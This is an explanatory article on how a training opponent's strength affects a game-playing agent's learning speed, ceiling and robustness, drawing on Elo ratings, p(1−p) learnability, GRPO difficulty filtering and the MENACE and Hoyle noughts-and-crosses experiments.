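# Do learning agents train faster against stronger opponents? Opponent strength, learning speed and robustness in self-play and mixed-skill games

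## What do "stronger opponent" and "faster learning" mean for a game-playing agent?

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as noughts and crosses, chess or poker. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Others learn from practice. They start with random or poor play, and a training procedure adjusts them based on the games they have played. Arthur Samuel's checkers program practised against copies of itself in the 1950s. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, came close to the best human players after 1.5 million games against itself. A learning agent needs an opponent for every game, which may be a beginner, an expert or a copy of the agent. Testing whether agents learn faster against stronger opponents requires measuring both the opponent's strength and the learner's improvement, and both are harder to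 measure than they may seem.

### One game, one update

In noughts and crosses, for example, the learner plays against a *training opponent*, which means any player it faces during training. On each turn it picks a square according to its *policy*, the rule that gives a move, or a probability for each possible move, in every situation. When the game ends, the learner receives a *reward*, say 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The training procedure then changes the policy to make choices that led to reward more likely. The learner plays the next game with the new policy, and the loop repeats thousands or millions of times. Researchers call this process *reinforcement learning*.

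There are many ways to do the altering. In *temporal-difference learning*, the method behind TD-Gammon, the program keeps an estimate V(s) of how well it will do from each position s, and after each turn it moves that estimate a little way towards the estimate for the next position s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the learner rates a position at 0.5 and wins on its next move. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.55. In later games, the estimate for the position one turn earlier will move towards 0.55, so the effect of the win spreads backwards through the game. The policy then favours moves that lead to highly rated positions.

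The opponent's replies determine which positions the learner sees, and its mistakes partly determine the result. The same position may be worth 0.9 against a novice who misses threats and 0.5 against a player who blocks them. The learner therefore always learns to play against a particular opponent. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) states that an agent's optimal policy depends on the policies of the other players. A policy that does as well as possible against a given opponent is called a *best response* to it.

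A *fixed opponent* does not change its play while the learner trains. In *self-play*, the learner plays against its current version or an earlier one. Earlier versions are kept as *checkpoints*, copies of the agent saved at particular moments in training. Hernandez and colleagues used a self-play scheme that copies the learner after every game, adds the copy to a pool and draws the next opponent at random from that pool. A checkpoint can also serve as a fixed opponent for another learner.

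### Putting a number on strength

The simplest measure is the *win rate*, the share of games won, with a draw usually counted as half a win. A win rate means little without knowing the opponent, since the same agent may score 95% against a random player and 20% against an expert.

The *Elo rating*, which comes from chess, tries to take the opponent into account. Each player has a number R, and the gap between two numbers predicts the score. Player A's expected score against player B is

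E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Self-Play*, part of an online course from the AI company Hugging Face, gives the example of a player rated 2600 facing one rated 2300. The Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.849 per game, or about 85 points from 100 games. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the maximum adjustment is 16 rating points, the higher-rated player gains about 2 for a win and loses about 14 for a defeat.

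This formula's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of agents for the board game Hex, fixed the scale by assigning a rating of zero to a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine. Most games have no perfect player available to anchor the scale, so ratings from different experiments cannot be compared.

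A deeper problem is that giving each player one number ranks all players in a single order, and rock-paper-scissors has no such order. A player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the first. If the three play each other equally often, they end with equal Elo ratings, and the formula predicts an even score for every pairing, although the same player wins every game within each pairing.

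Elo can also mispredict results when agents have a clear order of strength. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes three agents where A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Elo ratings that fit the first two results exactly would predict that A beats C in only about 57% of games. The errors grow when near-copies of an agent join the pool, which is a concern for self-play because a pool of checkpoints may contain many of them.

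Real games seem to combine a ranking by skill with cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game as a top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is narrow among the best players and broad lower down, where players of equal overall skill can have lopsided results against one another because their styles clash. Their mathematics implies that even noughts and crosses contains a loop of 47 strategies, each of which beats the one before it while the first beats the last. Few people would play such strategies, but a half-trained agent might. The label "stronger" is therefore least reliable for half-trained agents, which self-play produces in large numbers.

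### Exploitability, or strength against the worst case

One can avoid the choice of opponent by assuming the worst one. *Exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy, beyond the value of the game (the result that perfect play by both sides would give). Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

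exploitability = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

J is the average result for the first player, and π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies for the two seats. A perfect adversary plays against the agent from the first seat in the first term and from the second seat in the second term. When exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average over the two seats. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock is as exploitable as a policy can be, because paper beats it every time. Choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

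But random choice also wins nothing on average against any opponent, so an agent can have low exploitability without getting good results. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both for 43 programs, mostly entries from old programming competitions, in matches of 1,000 rounds. It approximated exploitability by each program's worst average loss to any of the 43.

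| Player | Average gain per match | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Random choice | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The 9 for random choice is noise, and its true value is zero. Phasenbott earns more than Biopic against the field but is three times as exploitable, so which is the stronger opponent depends on whether strength is measured by earnings or by exploitability.

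Computing exact exploitability takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every reply an adversary could make. Rudolph and colleagues did it for five games with millions of situations each, including a version of noughts and crosses in which the players cannot see each other's marks. In larger games, researchers train an adversary and report how much it wins, which shows only that the agent is at least that exploitable. This minimum can still be surprisingly high. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that do not play Go well but won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program running at superhuman strength.

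### When the weakest agent is also the strongest

Hernandez and colleagues encountered the ambiguity when they needed a weak and a strong fixed opponent for an experiment in Connect4, where players drop discs into a grid to make a line of four. They trained one agent by self-play and saved checkpoints after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. Later checkpoints consistently beat earlier ones over 1,000 games per pairing, so by that test the 200,000-game agent was the weakest.

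The learners in the main experiment would use tree search, looking ahead by trying out possible continuations, so the researchers also measured the checkpoints against a tree-search player. They counted how many search iterations per move that player needed to win 80% of its games. It needed 95 against the 200,000-game agent and 79 against both the 400,000- and 600,000-game agents, so the researchers labelled the youngest checkpoint "strong" and the oldest "weak".

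They offer two explanations. The later checkpoints may have learned to exploit particular weaknesses in their own earlier versions that an unrelated player does not share. The youngest agent also played very randomly, which may have disrupted the shallow plans of a search with a small budget. Both explanations are hypotheses, and the checkpoints all come from one training run in one game. Even so, a researcher who trained learners against these two agents could report from the same data that stronger opponents help or that they hurt, depending on which test of strength the researcher used.

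### Speed, ceiling and breadth

"Learning faster" is equally ambiguous. Strictly, *speed* is how much practice a learner needs to reach a given standard. In *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) call this time to threshold and distinguish it from asymptotic performance, the level at which improvement stops (the learner's *ceiling*). A learner that improves quickly may level off below one that improves slowly.

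Suppose two learners are measured against the same reference player. The first reaches a 65% win rate within 20,000 games and stays there. The second needs 50,000 games to reach 60% but goes on to 80%. The first learner is faster if the standard is 60%, but it never reaches a standard of 70%. When an experiment stops after a set amount of practice, it can be hard to tell whether a learner that is behind is only slow or has a low ceiling. Rudolph and colleagues stopped their runs at 10 million steps, though they noted that in preliminary tests all their algorithms seemed to keep improving after that.

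*Breadth* is how well the learner copes with *held-out opponents*, players that the experimenters use only for testing. It can be poor even when speed and ceiling both look excellent. In the rock-paper-scissors study, a learner that practised against all 43 programs eventually won about 220 points per match against them. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it against 33 and tested it on the other ten, it won 120 to 130 points per match, so what it had learned carried over only in part.

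The gap can be much wider with a single training opponent. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. It used a language model to evolve programs against one opponent each. Together, these programs beat or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. Beating the training opponent but failing against others is called *overfitting to an opponent*.

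### The same examiner and the same budget

None of these outcomes can be measured from the learner's results in training. In pure self-play, the win rate stays near one half whether or not the agent improves, because the two sides change together. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots against each other and explained why such scores are ambiguous. A flat score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally, and a rising score may mean only that the opponent has got worse. Both sides may even cycle, dropping old strategies and rediscovering them, while making progress against the current opponent at every step.

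Training win rates are even easier to misread when the opponents are fixed. A learner that trains against an expert may win 10% of its games and one that trains against a novice 95%, but these rates don't show which learner plays better. To compare them, both have to face a common opponent, preferably one that neither has met, because a learner has an advantage against its own training partner. Several such opponents are safer than one because wins can form cycles, but simply counting wins can also mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the case of a player that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and so ranks above one that defeats 498, even if it loses to that player directly.

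In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite search programs while the opponents grew harder in stages. Raw scores from different stages would not have been comparable, so the researchers scored each new program by how much it improved on a fixed reference program that faced the same opponents. Rudolph and colleagues complain that results from different papers on games with hidden information can't be compared directly, because researchers have no agreed set of opponents.

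Narvekar and colleagues list processor time, elapsed time, games and moves as possible units for measuring practice, and the choice of unit can reverse a result. Suppose a learner reaches a certain standard after 10,000 games against an expert or 15,000 against a novice. Measured in games, it learns faster against the expert. But if it makes 20 moves per game against the expert and ten against the novice, it needs 200,000 moves with the expert and only 150,000 with the novice. If the expert also takes a tenth of a second to choose each move, this adds more than five hours to training, while a novice that moves at random adds almost no time.

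Learners given the same amount of time can play different numbers of games. Hernandez and colleagues gave every learner 48 hours, and the number of games played in that time varied with their length. Lanctot and colleagues gave some of their learners a longer memory of past rounds but the same 12 days of computing. One learning method played about 316,000 matches with a memory of 100 rounds and about 66,000 with a memory of 1,000. Training against an expert also requires an expert, which may have taken millions of games to produce, while self-play does not. Narvekar and colleagues ask whether any earlier training that a learner benefits from should count toward its total training.

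### The popular view

Many introductions to the subject state confidently which opponents are best. Hugging Face's course gives the example of a child who has just started to play football. According to the course, the child would always lose to a very good player and have no chance to learn, while a learner who plays a very weak opponent picks up habits that are useless against better players. On this view, the best opponent matches the learner's level and improves as the learner does, as happens in self-play.

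There are reasons to think that agents may learn the most from even games, but the analogy does not establish this, and it combines two claims that need separate tests. The warning about strong opponents is mainly about speed, because a learner that never wins should take longer to reach a given standard, or never reach it. The warning about weak opponents is about how good the learner can eventually become and how widely its skills apply, because it could improve very quickly against a poor player and still have learned the wrong things.

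## Why should an opponent's strength affect how much a game teaches?

The claim that agents learn most from even games has a mathematical basis. When one side almost always wins, the result is nearly certain in advance, so it provides little information for improving the policy. But the opponent also affects which positions the learner encounters, and some training methods learn from every position, whoever wins. An equal opponent may therefore provide the most informative results but not the most useful positions.

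### The information in a win or a loss

In a game without draws, the expected score in the Elo formula is simply the learner's chance of winning, p. Plotted against the learner's rating lead over its opponent, p follows an S-shaped or *logistic* curve, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is the increase in the chance of winning for each rating point the learner gains:

slope = (ln 10 / 400) × p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0058 × p(1 − p)

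The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If the learner improves by ten rating points, its win rate rises by about 1.4 percentage points against an equal opponent, 0.5 against an opponent 400 rating points stronger, and 0.06 against one 800 rating points stronger.

Results are also noisy. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), so the noise shrinks in lopsided games too, but its standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the slope. *Fisher information* measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, here the learner's skill. It equals the square of the slope divided by the variance, and this simplifies to a constant times p(1 − p). The number of games needed to detect a small improvement is inversely proportional to the Fisher information.

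| Learner's deficit in Elo points | Chance of winning, p | p(1 − p) | Games needed to detect a small improvement (even games = 1) | Chance that eight games include both a win and a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 99% |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 89% |
| 400 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 3.0 | 53% |
| 800 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 25.5 | 8% |

*LearnAlign* (2025), a method for selecting training problems, scores problems by p(1 − p) and gives three justifications, one of which is the link to Fisher information. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) calls this product *learnability* and explains it more simply. The learner has a probability p of getting a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve, so the product roughly measures expected improvement.

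The table would be the same if the learner were ahead by those margins. By this argument, beating a beginner 99% of the time teaches as little per game as losing to an expert 99% of the time, and playing an equal opponent teaches more than either. A gap of 200 points in either direction only slightly reduces how much each game teaches.

The derivation treats skill as one number that rises in small steps, but some improvements are large and sudden. A learner that loses nearly every game to the same opening trap may look 800 points weaker than its opponent, and learning to avoid the trap could close most of the gap at once.

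Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, derived p(1 − p) without using ratings. Many training methods compare each result with the learner's average. If the learner wins 1% of its games, a loss counts as −0.01, which changes almost nothing, and a win counts as +0.99 but is rare. Foster and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that for such methods the gain from one small update is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the policy. This is only an upper limit, so a high p(1 − p) doesn't guarantee that the learner will improve. They give the example of a model asked whether a coin has just landed heads or tails, which is right half the time, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but has nothing to learn. The same is true of a game of pure luck.

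Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument about how far a language model's starting policy is from the best policy that training could reach. They state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where p is the starting policy's success rate and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from that policy. The inequality does not hold in general. With p at 0.5 and β at 0.1, it gives a minimum of 12.5, but their exact formula gives a distance of 4.3. With that β, the exact distance is largest at p = 0.1, so the starting policy is furthest from the best one on tasks the model usually fails. Hard tasks can therefore leave more to learn, even though each attempt teaches less.

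### Groups that all end the same way

With some training methods, an agent learns nothing from predictable results. Many language models now train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the group does not change the policy.

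For a group of eight games, the chance of getting at least one win and one loss is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance of a mixed group, one with both wins and losses, is about 99% in even games, 53% at a deficit of 400 points and 8% at 800. A learner 800 points behind would therefore waste more than nine groups in ten. Playing 64 games per group would raise its chance of a mixed group to 47%, but would take eight times as many games.

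Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) point out in *ThinkPrior* that all mixed groups, those with both wins and losses, carry the same total weight. If a group of eight contains one win, the win scores about 2.5 and each loss about −0.35. If it contains four wins, each win scores 0.94 and each loss −0.94. The squares of the scores add up to seven in both cases. Moderately strong opponents therefore weaken GRPO's training signal less than p(1 − p) would suggest. When an equal opponent is replaced by one 400 points stronger, p(1 − p) falls by two thirds, but the chance of a mixed group falls by less than half.

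A lone win against a strong opponent will also have a large effect on the policy, whatever caused it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, warns of a similar problem with tasks that the model nearly always solves. When few groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, small errors in the answer-checking program can dominate what the model learns. The rules of a game leave less room for scoring errors, but a lucky dice roll or an opponent's mistake could have the same effect.

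When two learners train against each other and one becomes much stronger, neither learns much from the results.

### Choosing tasks that the learner sometimes solves

Most tests of these ideas use mazes or maths problems rather than opponents. A problem that a model solves half the time is similar to an opponent it beats half the time, except that an opponent can respond to the model's moves and change its strategy.

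In robot navigation and maze tasks, Rutherford and colleagues examined earlier methods that tried to choose levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, but had to estimate that shortfall. They found that these estimates mostly tracked the agent's success rate, so the agent spent much of its practice on levels it had already mastered. They instead tested the agent on thousands of random levels, kept those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and mixed them with random ones during training. Agents trained this way outperformed those trained with the earlier methods in four environments. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar had already used such a score in 2019 to choose among saved opponents, according to *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025).

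Foster and colleagues applied the same rule to language models learning maths. Their models matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Each step can take longer, though, because the model has to attempt many candidate problems that are then discarded. In one setup, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220. On competition problems, that setup needed 2.5 times fewer steps, so training was still about twice as fast overall.

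Bae and colleagues measured success rates at every training step and discarded problems outside a chosen band. A small model averaged 26.3% on five maths tests with no filter, and 30.1% when it trained only on problems it solved 30 to 70% of the time. With the narrowest band, 40 to 60%, the model passed the unfiltered model's best validation score in under half the updates, but it had to attempt so many problems to fill each batch that training took longer overall. Removing only hard problems or only easy ones gave averages of 23.8 to 25.9%, slightly worse than no filter. These small differences may be noise, since a single question on one of the five tests changed that test's score by about 3.3 points.

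Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, avoided the wasted attempts by training a second, smaller model to predict which problems would give mixed results. Across five language models, this method reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28 to 64% fewer steps. Both methods had eight processors, and the new method used one of them for the predictor. A rival method that predicts success rates and aims for a target rate failed to reach GRPO's final accuracy with four of the five models. The rival also looks for problems of middling difficulty, so looking for them does not by itself ensure faster learning, and a training system also has to identify them accurately.

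Having more mixed groups does not always improve learning. Sha and colleagues used a smaller model's answers to estimate each problem's difficulty before training. Compared with learning the difficulties from scratch, this more than halved the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps, but final accuracy did not clearly differ over 16 runs of each method.

### Is an even score the best target?

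Experiments do not always favour p = 0.5, where the formulas peak. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths problems. Ordinary GRPO reached 64.4% accuracy, and training only on problems with success rates around one half reached 64.5%. A staged schedule that moved on to problems solved 25 to 50% of the time reached 65.9%, but when it continued to problems solved 12.5 to 37.5% of the time, accuracy fell to 64.1%. Under the Elo formula, a learner would be expected to score 25 to 50% against opponents up to about 190 points stronger, and 12.5 to 37.5% against opponents about 90 to 340 points stronger. The differences between schedules are small, and it is unknown whether the same ranges would suit games.

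Training on tasks far beyond the learner's ability works less well. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets of different difficulty on three models. Medium problems gave the best average for every model, though they beat the full set by less than one point, while training on problems that the model never solved lowered the average by 1 to 11 points. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model did worse on hard problems after training on them. It scored 24.9% on problems from the fourth of five difficulty levels when training included the two hardest levels, and 29.0% when training left them out.

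Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seem to contradict this. They trained models on only a tenth of the available problems and found that the hardest tenth worked best. On grade-school maths, it raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth. But the "hardest" problems were those the starting model failed most often in a fairly easy collection, and many soon became solvable. For one model, 34% of training steps on the hard set produced mixed groups, compared with under 4% on the easy set, which the model quickly mastered.

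This result is relevant to fixed opponents. A learner that starts 200 points below its opponent draws level after gaining 200 points, and its results are still fairly informative after it gains 400. A learner that starts 200 points above its opponent only moves further away as it improves. For a long training run, the best fixed opponent may therefore be somewhat too strong at the start, provided the learner wins often enough to begin improving.

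Developers of language models tend to train on a wide band of difficulty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many use only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. In a game, the same range of win rates would allow opponents up to about 240 Elo points weaker or stronger than the learner.

### The positions an opponent brings about

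A learner can have the same win rate against two opponents and still learn different things from them, because they lead it into different positions. In noughts and crosses, if the opponent has two crosses in a line and the learner fails to block them on its second move, an expert completes the line at once. A random player chooses among five empty squares, so it completes the line only one time in five. The learner always loses to the expert after this mistake, but the random player often fails to punish it. The learner may even win, and training can then reinforce the bad move.

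Playing only against experts can also keep a learner from seeing parts of the game. In noughts and crosses, an expert rarely leaves two noughts in a line unblocked, so the learner gets little practice at completing a line. If the expert always makes the same move in the same position, the games differ only when the learner varies its own moves. If neither side varies its moves, they repeat the same game whenever the same side starts. The computer scientist Susan Epstein tested this effect in the 1990s using trainers with adjustable skill.

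Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, measured what different opponents contribute to the training data. Their language model played six games, including noughts and crosses and Connect Four, against a random player, a copy of itself and tree-search players of increasing strength. It collected fewer actions against very weak and very strong opponents, and self-play gave the most even balance of good and bad moves. The researchers attribute this to the stronger side winning repeatedly with the same strategies. They then duplicated data from games against the weakest tree-search player to match the amount from self-play, which added no new positions. The resulting agent played worse than one trained on the original data, and adjusting the balance of good and bad moves to match self-play lowered its win rate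 by a further 3%.

This evidence does not completely isolate the effect of coverage. Zhang and colleagues labelled a move by how often it led to a win, so a strong opponent reduced the number of moves labelled good as well as the variety of play. The random player is a cleaner comparison because the untrained model won 57% of its games against it, which makes p(1 − p) 0.246, almost the same as in self-play. Self-play still produced the better agent, which suggests that the random player's moves mattered as well as the results. However, the 57% is an average over six games and may hide lopsided results in some of them.

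Each kind of opponent leaves gaps in what the learner experiences. A strong opponent shows the learner positions that arise from good play, though perhaps few of them. A weak opponent may reach many positions, but capable players would avoid a lot of them. A copy of the learner makes mistakes that the learner can exploit but shares its blind spots, and neither side may ever try a move that would expose them.

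How much a game teaches also depends on where it starts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a training system that chooses an opponent and a level together in laser-tag and car-racing games. The most useful pairing may not include the opponent or the level that looks best on average. In a board game, a designer could similarly start the learner from a favourable position, which would make its games against an expert closer without weakening the expert.

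### Learning from every position of a lost game

A game contains many positions but only one result. Temporal-difference learning can use every position, because it spreads the effect of a loss back to earlier positions, as it does with a win. A learner that loses every game can still discover which positions are dangerous.

The effect does not last if all positions lead to defeat. With a step size of 0.1, a position's estimated value falls from 0.5 to 0.06 after 20 losses from it and to 0.007 after 40. Once every position has a value near zero, no move looks better than another.

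The theorem of Foster and colleagues makes the limit more precise and also covers methods that score a move by the change in the estimated chance of winning. When the estimates are accurate, the average squared changes over a game sum to exactly p(1 − p), the variance of the final result. Scoring each step therefore helps identify the moves that mattered, but it does not increase the total signal for changing the policy. Their experiments agree with this. PPO and VinePPO, which score individual steps, still needed 1.9 to 3.3 times fewer training steps when the researchers selected problems by p(1 − p).

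But the theorem assumes accurate estimates, and a beginner's estimates are poor. Correcting them is a form of learning, and a lost game can provide many corrections. Estimates can also carry over between opponents, so a learner that has played evenly matched opponents may recognise that it had a good position against an expert until one bad move, even though it lost. If the program learns from both players' positions, each game it loses also gives it an example of winning play.

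Extra information about progress can help further. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) added a language model's judgements of intermediate steps to the usual reward for success. Training then reached the same success rate in about 1.8 times fewer training steps on robot tasks, but only about 1.1 times fewer on maths problems. The judgements came from a separate judge, so these gains do not show how much a learner could learn from its own estimates.

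The value estimates depend on the opponent. A careless position may get a high value in training against a random player, while values learned against an expert are closer to those under good play by both sides. A learner that can use these better targets has a reason to prefer stronger opponents than p(1 − p) alone would recommend, as long as some of its moves lead to better outcomes than others. This is possible in noughts and crosses even against a perfect player, because good defence earns a draw. If the expert wins whatever the learner does, the results don't show which moves are better.

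## What happens when a trainer's skill can be set exactly?

Noughts and crosses is small enough for a computer to work out the best reply to every position. Experimenters can therefore build a perfect training opponent, weaken it by a known amount and compare what a learner learns from each version. Epstein (1994) did this in *Toward an Ideal Trainer* with a learning program called Hoyle. Results from an older learner, made of matchboxes, show that scores from the training games can be misleading.

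### A score that climbs fastest against a random player

In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Donald Michie (1963) describes MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses machine he made in 1961 from matchboxes and coloured beads. MENACE always moves first, and it has a box for each of the 287 essentially different positions it can face (later builders count 304). Each bead's colour stands for a free square. To make a move, the operator shakes and tilts the box for the current position, and the first bead to reach the front decides the square. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that decided each move. After a draw, the operator puts each of these beads back with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more.

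Michie plotted the machine's first tournament, against a human, as a line that falls one step for a loss and rises one step for a draw and three for a win. He measured the machine's skill by the slope of the line. This works only if the opponent stays the same, but the human kept switching replies to the machine's opening move.

In *Machine Learning Explained*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks simulated MENACE on a computer and trained it from scratch for 4,000 games against each of three opponents. One moved at random, one played perfectly, and one made 25% of its moves at random and played the rest perfectly. He then switched off the learning and tested each trained machine against all three. The table gives the percentages of wins, draws and losses.

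| Training opponent | Tested against random player | Tested against perfect player | Tested against player with 25% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| 25% random moves | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

On Michie's graph, the line rises by one step per game for a machine that draws every game against the perfect player, which is the best possible result against that opponent. Against the random player, the line rises by about 1.6 steps per game for an untrained MENACE and by 2.6 for one trained against that player. The line climbs fastest against the worst opponent, even before the machine has learned anything. Yet the machine trained against the random player loses 72% of its games to the perfect player, only slightly fewer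 than the 76% it lost with no training.

Against the perfect player, MENACE usually learned to draw every time within about 200 games. Against the player that moved randomly 25% of the time, it needed about 400 games to get good at avoiding losses and was still slowly improving after 4,000. But the slower training produced the best player overall, which almost never lost to the perfect player and beat the other two opponents more often than either of the other trained machines did.

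Michie had also run a computer version of his machine and thought that learning from random play was "enormously more difficult and time-consuming" than learning from expert play. An expert's choices lead to only a small part of the *game tree*, the branching set of all possible games, so the learner has fewer positions to master. This makes learning faster but leaves the learner unprepared for other positions. The machine that trained against the perfect player lost 14% of its games against the random player, which a perfect player would never do. Brooks suggests that it also missed chances to win because it had never won in training, so no winning moves had gained beads.

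A perfect opponent can stop the learning. In *Menace*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, Oliver Child describes a version that lost to a perfect player so often that some boxes ran out of beads, including the one for the opening move. With no bead to draw, the machine had to resign. Adding beads to the opening box solved the problem but slowed the learning. Brooks's simulation never removes the last bead from a box. Michie's later program compared each result with the average of earlier ones, so a draw counted as a success if the learner usually lost and as a failure if it usually won.

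### Hoyle and its adjustable trainer

Hoyle started out much better prepared than MENACE, with the rules of a game and 23 procedures, called Advisors, that rated moves for different reasons. Seven of them had priority. For example, one chose a winning move if there was one, and another blocked an opponent who was about to win. If these seven did not settle the choice, the program added up the ratings from the other 16 and made the move with the highest total.

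The program learned by storing information that the Advisors could use, such as which openings had led to which results. After either side lost a game, it went back to the loser's last unforced move and searched for a better one for a few seconds. It also stored positions that it had worked out were certain wins or losses.

The trainer was a perfect player with an adjustable amount of noise. At 10% noise, it had a 10% chance on each turn of making a random legal move, which might still be a good one. If it made four moves in a game, about two games in three would have no random moves. When several moves were equally good, it chose among them at random. Epstein tested noise levels from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and, in a separate condition, had Hoyle train against itself.

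Hoyle trained until it had played ten games in a row without a loss. With learning turned off, it then played 20 test games against each of four challengers: a perfect player, an "expert" with 10% noise, a "novice" with 70% noise and a random player. Each trial ran five times, so each test percentage comes from 100 games. *Reliability* is the percentage of games that Hoyle won or drew, and *power* is the percentage it won. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw in all three games, so a perfect player has a reliability of 100% against anyone but can never beat another perfect player.

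### Noughts and crosses, achi and a reversed game

One position in noughts and crosses shows what a perfect trainer can miss. *Learning in the Right Places* (Epstein, 1993) describes a game in which the opponent holds two opposite corners and Hoyle holds the centre. Hoyle's built-in Advisors always led it to take a third corner, which lets the opponent win by making two threats at once. Taking a side square would have kept the draw. Losing from this position once, against an expert, taught Hoyle all it still needed to play perfectly.

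But a perfect trainer produces this position only if it happens to open in a corner and then take the opposite corner, though other moves are just as good. If Hoyle goes ten games without a loss before that happens, training ends with the weakness still there.

Epstein also trained Hoyle at achi and *lose tic-tac-toe*. In achi, players place pieces on a three-by-three board and then slide them, trying to get three in a row. Lose tic-tac-toe is noughts and crosses, except that a player who completes a line of three loses. She reports consistent results across the three games. Her detailed figures are for lose tic-tac-toe, which was the hardest for Hoyle to learn and showed the trainer's influence most clearly.

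In lose tic-tac-toe, the first player is safe only after opening in the centre, and can then answer each move with its mirror image through the centre. Beginners tend to think the centre is a bad opening, and Hoyle's built-in rules also counted against it. No trainer made Hoyle reliable against all four challengers.

| Trainer in lose tic-tac-toe | Average training games | Reliability against perfect player | Against expert | Against novice | Against random player |
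|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 36 | 100% | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| 10% noise | 46 | 57% | 91% | 84% | 78% |
| 20% noise | 69 | 60% | 96% | 86% | 79% |
| 40% noise | 95 | 58% | 89% | 81% | 86% |
| 70% noise | 86 | 41% | 63% | 83% | 82% |
| 100% noise | 58 | 57% | 66% | 80% | 87% |
| Hoyle itself | 71 | 39% | 54% | 77% | 78% |

Only the perfect trainer taught Hoyle to never lose to the perfect challenger, and training with it took the fewest games. By that standard, Hoyle learned fastest from the strongest opponent. But after this training, Hoyle did worse as its opponents got weaker, and it lost 19% of its games to a player that moved at random.

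A perfect trainer never makes a mistake, so Hoyle never encountered the positions that follow one. As Hoyle's play improved, its games moved closer to the *perfect play skeleton*, the part of the game tree that two perfect players can reach against each other. Hoyle stored only 89 items of information on average after training against the perfect player, compared with 136 to 326 after training against the noisy trainers. The weaker challengers then took the game outside the skeleton, where what Hoyle had learned from the perfect player was of little use.

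Noise brought Hoyle into more positions but did not make it more reliable overall. Epstein concluded that the most useful positions are not scattered randomly through the game tree. She called them *key nodes*, a smallest set of positions from which a particular learner can learn everything it needs to play expertly. If key nodes are rare, a trainer that makes random moves will mostly lead the learner to positions from which it learns little.

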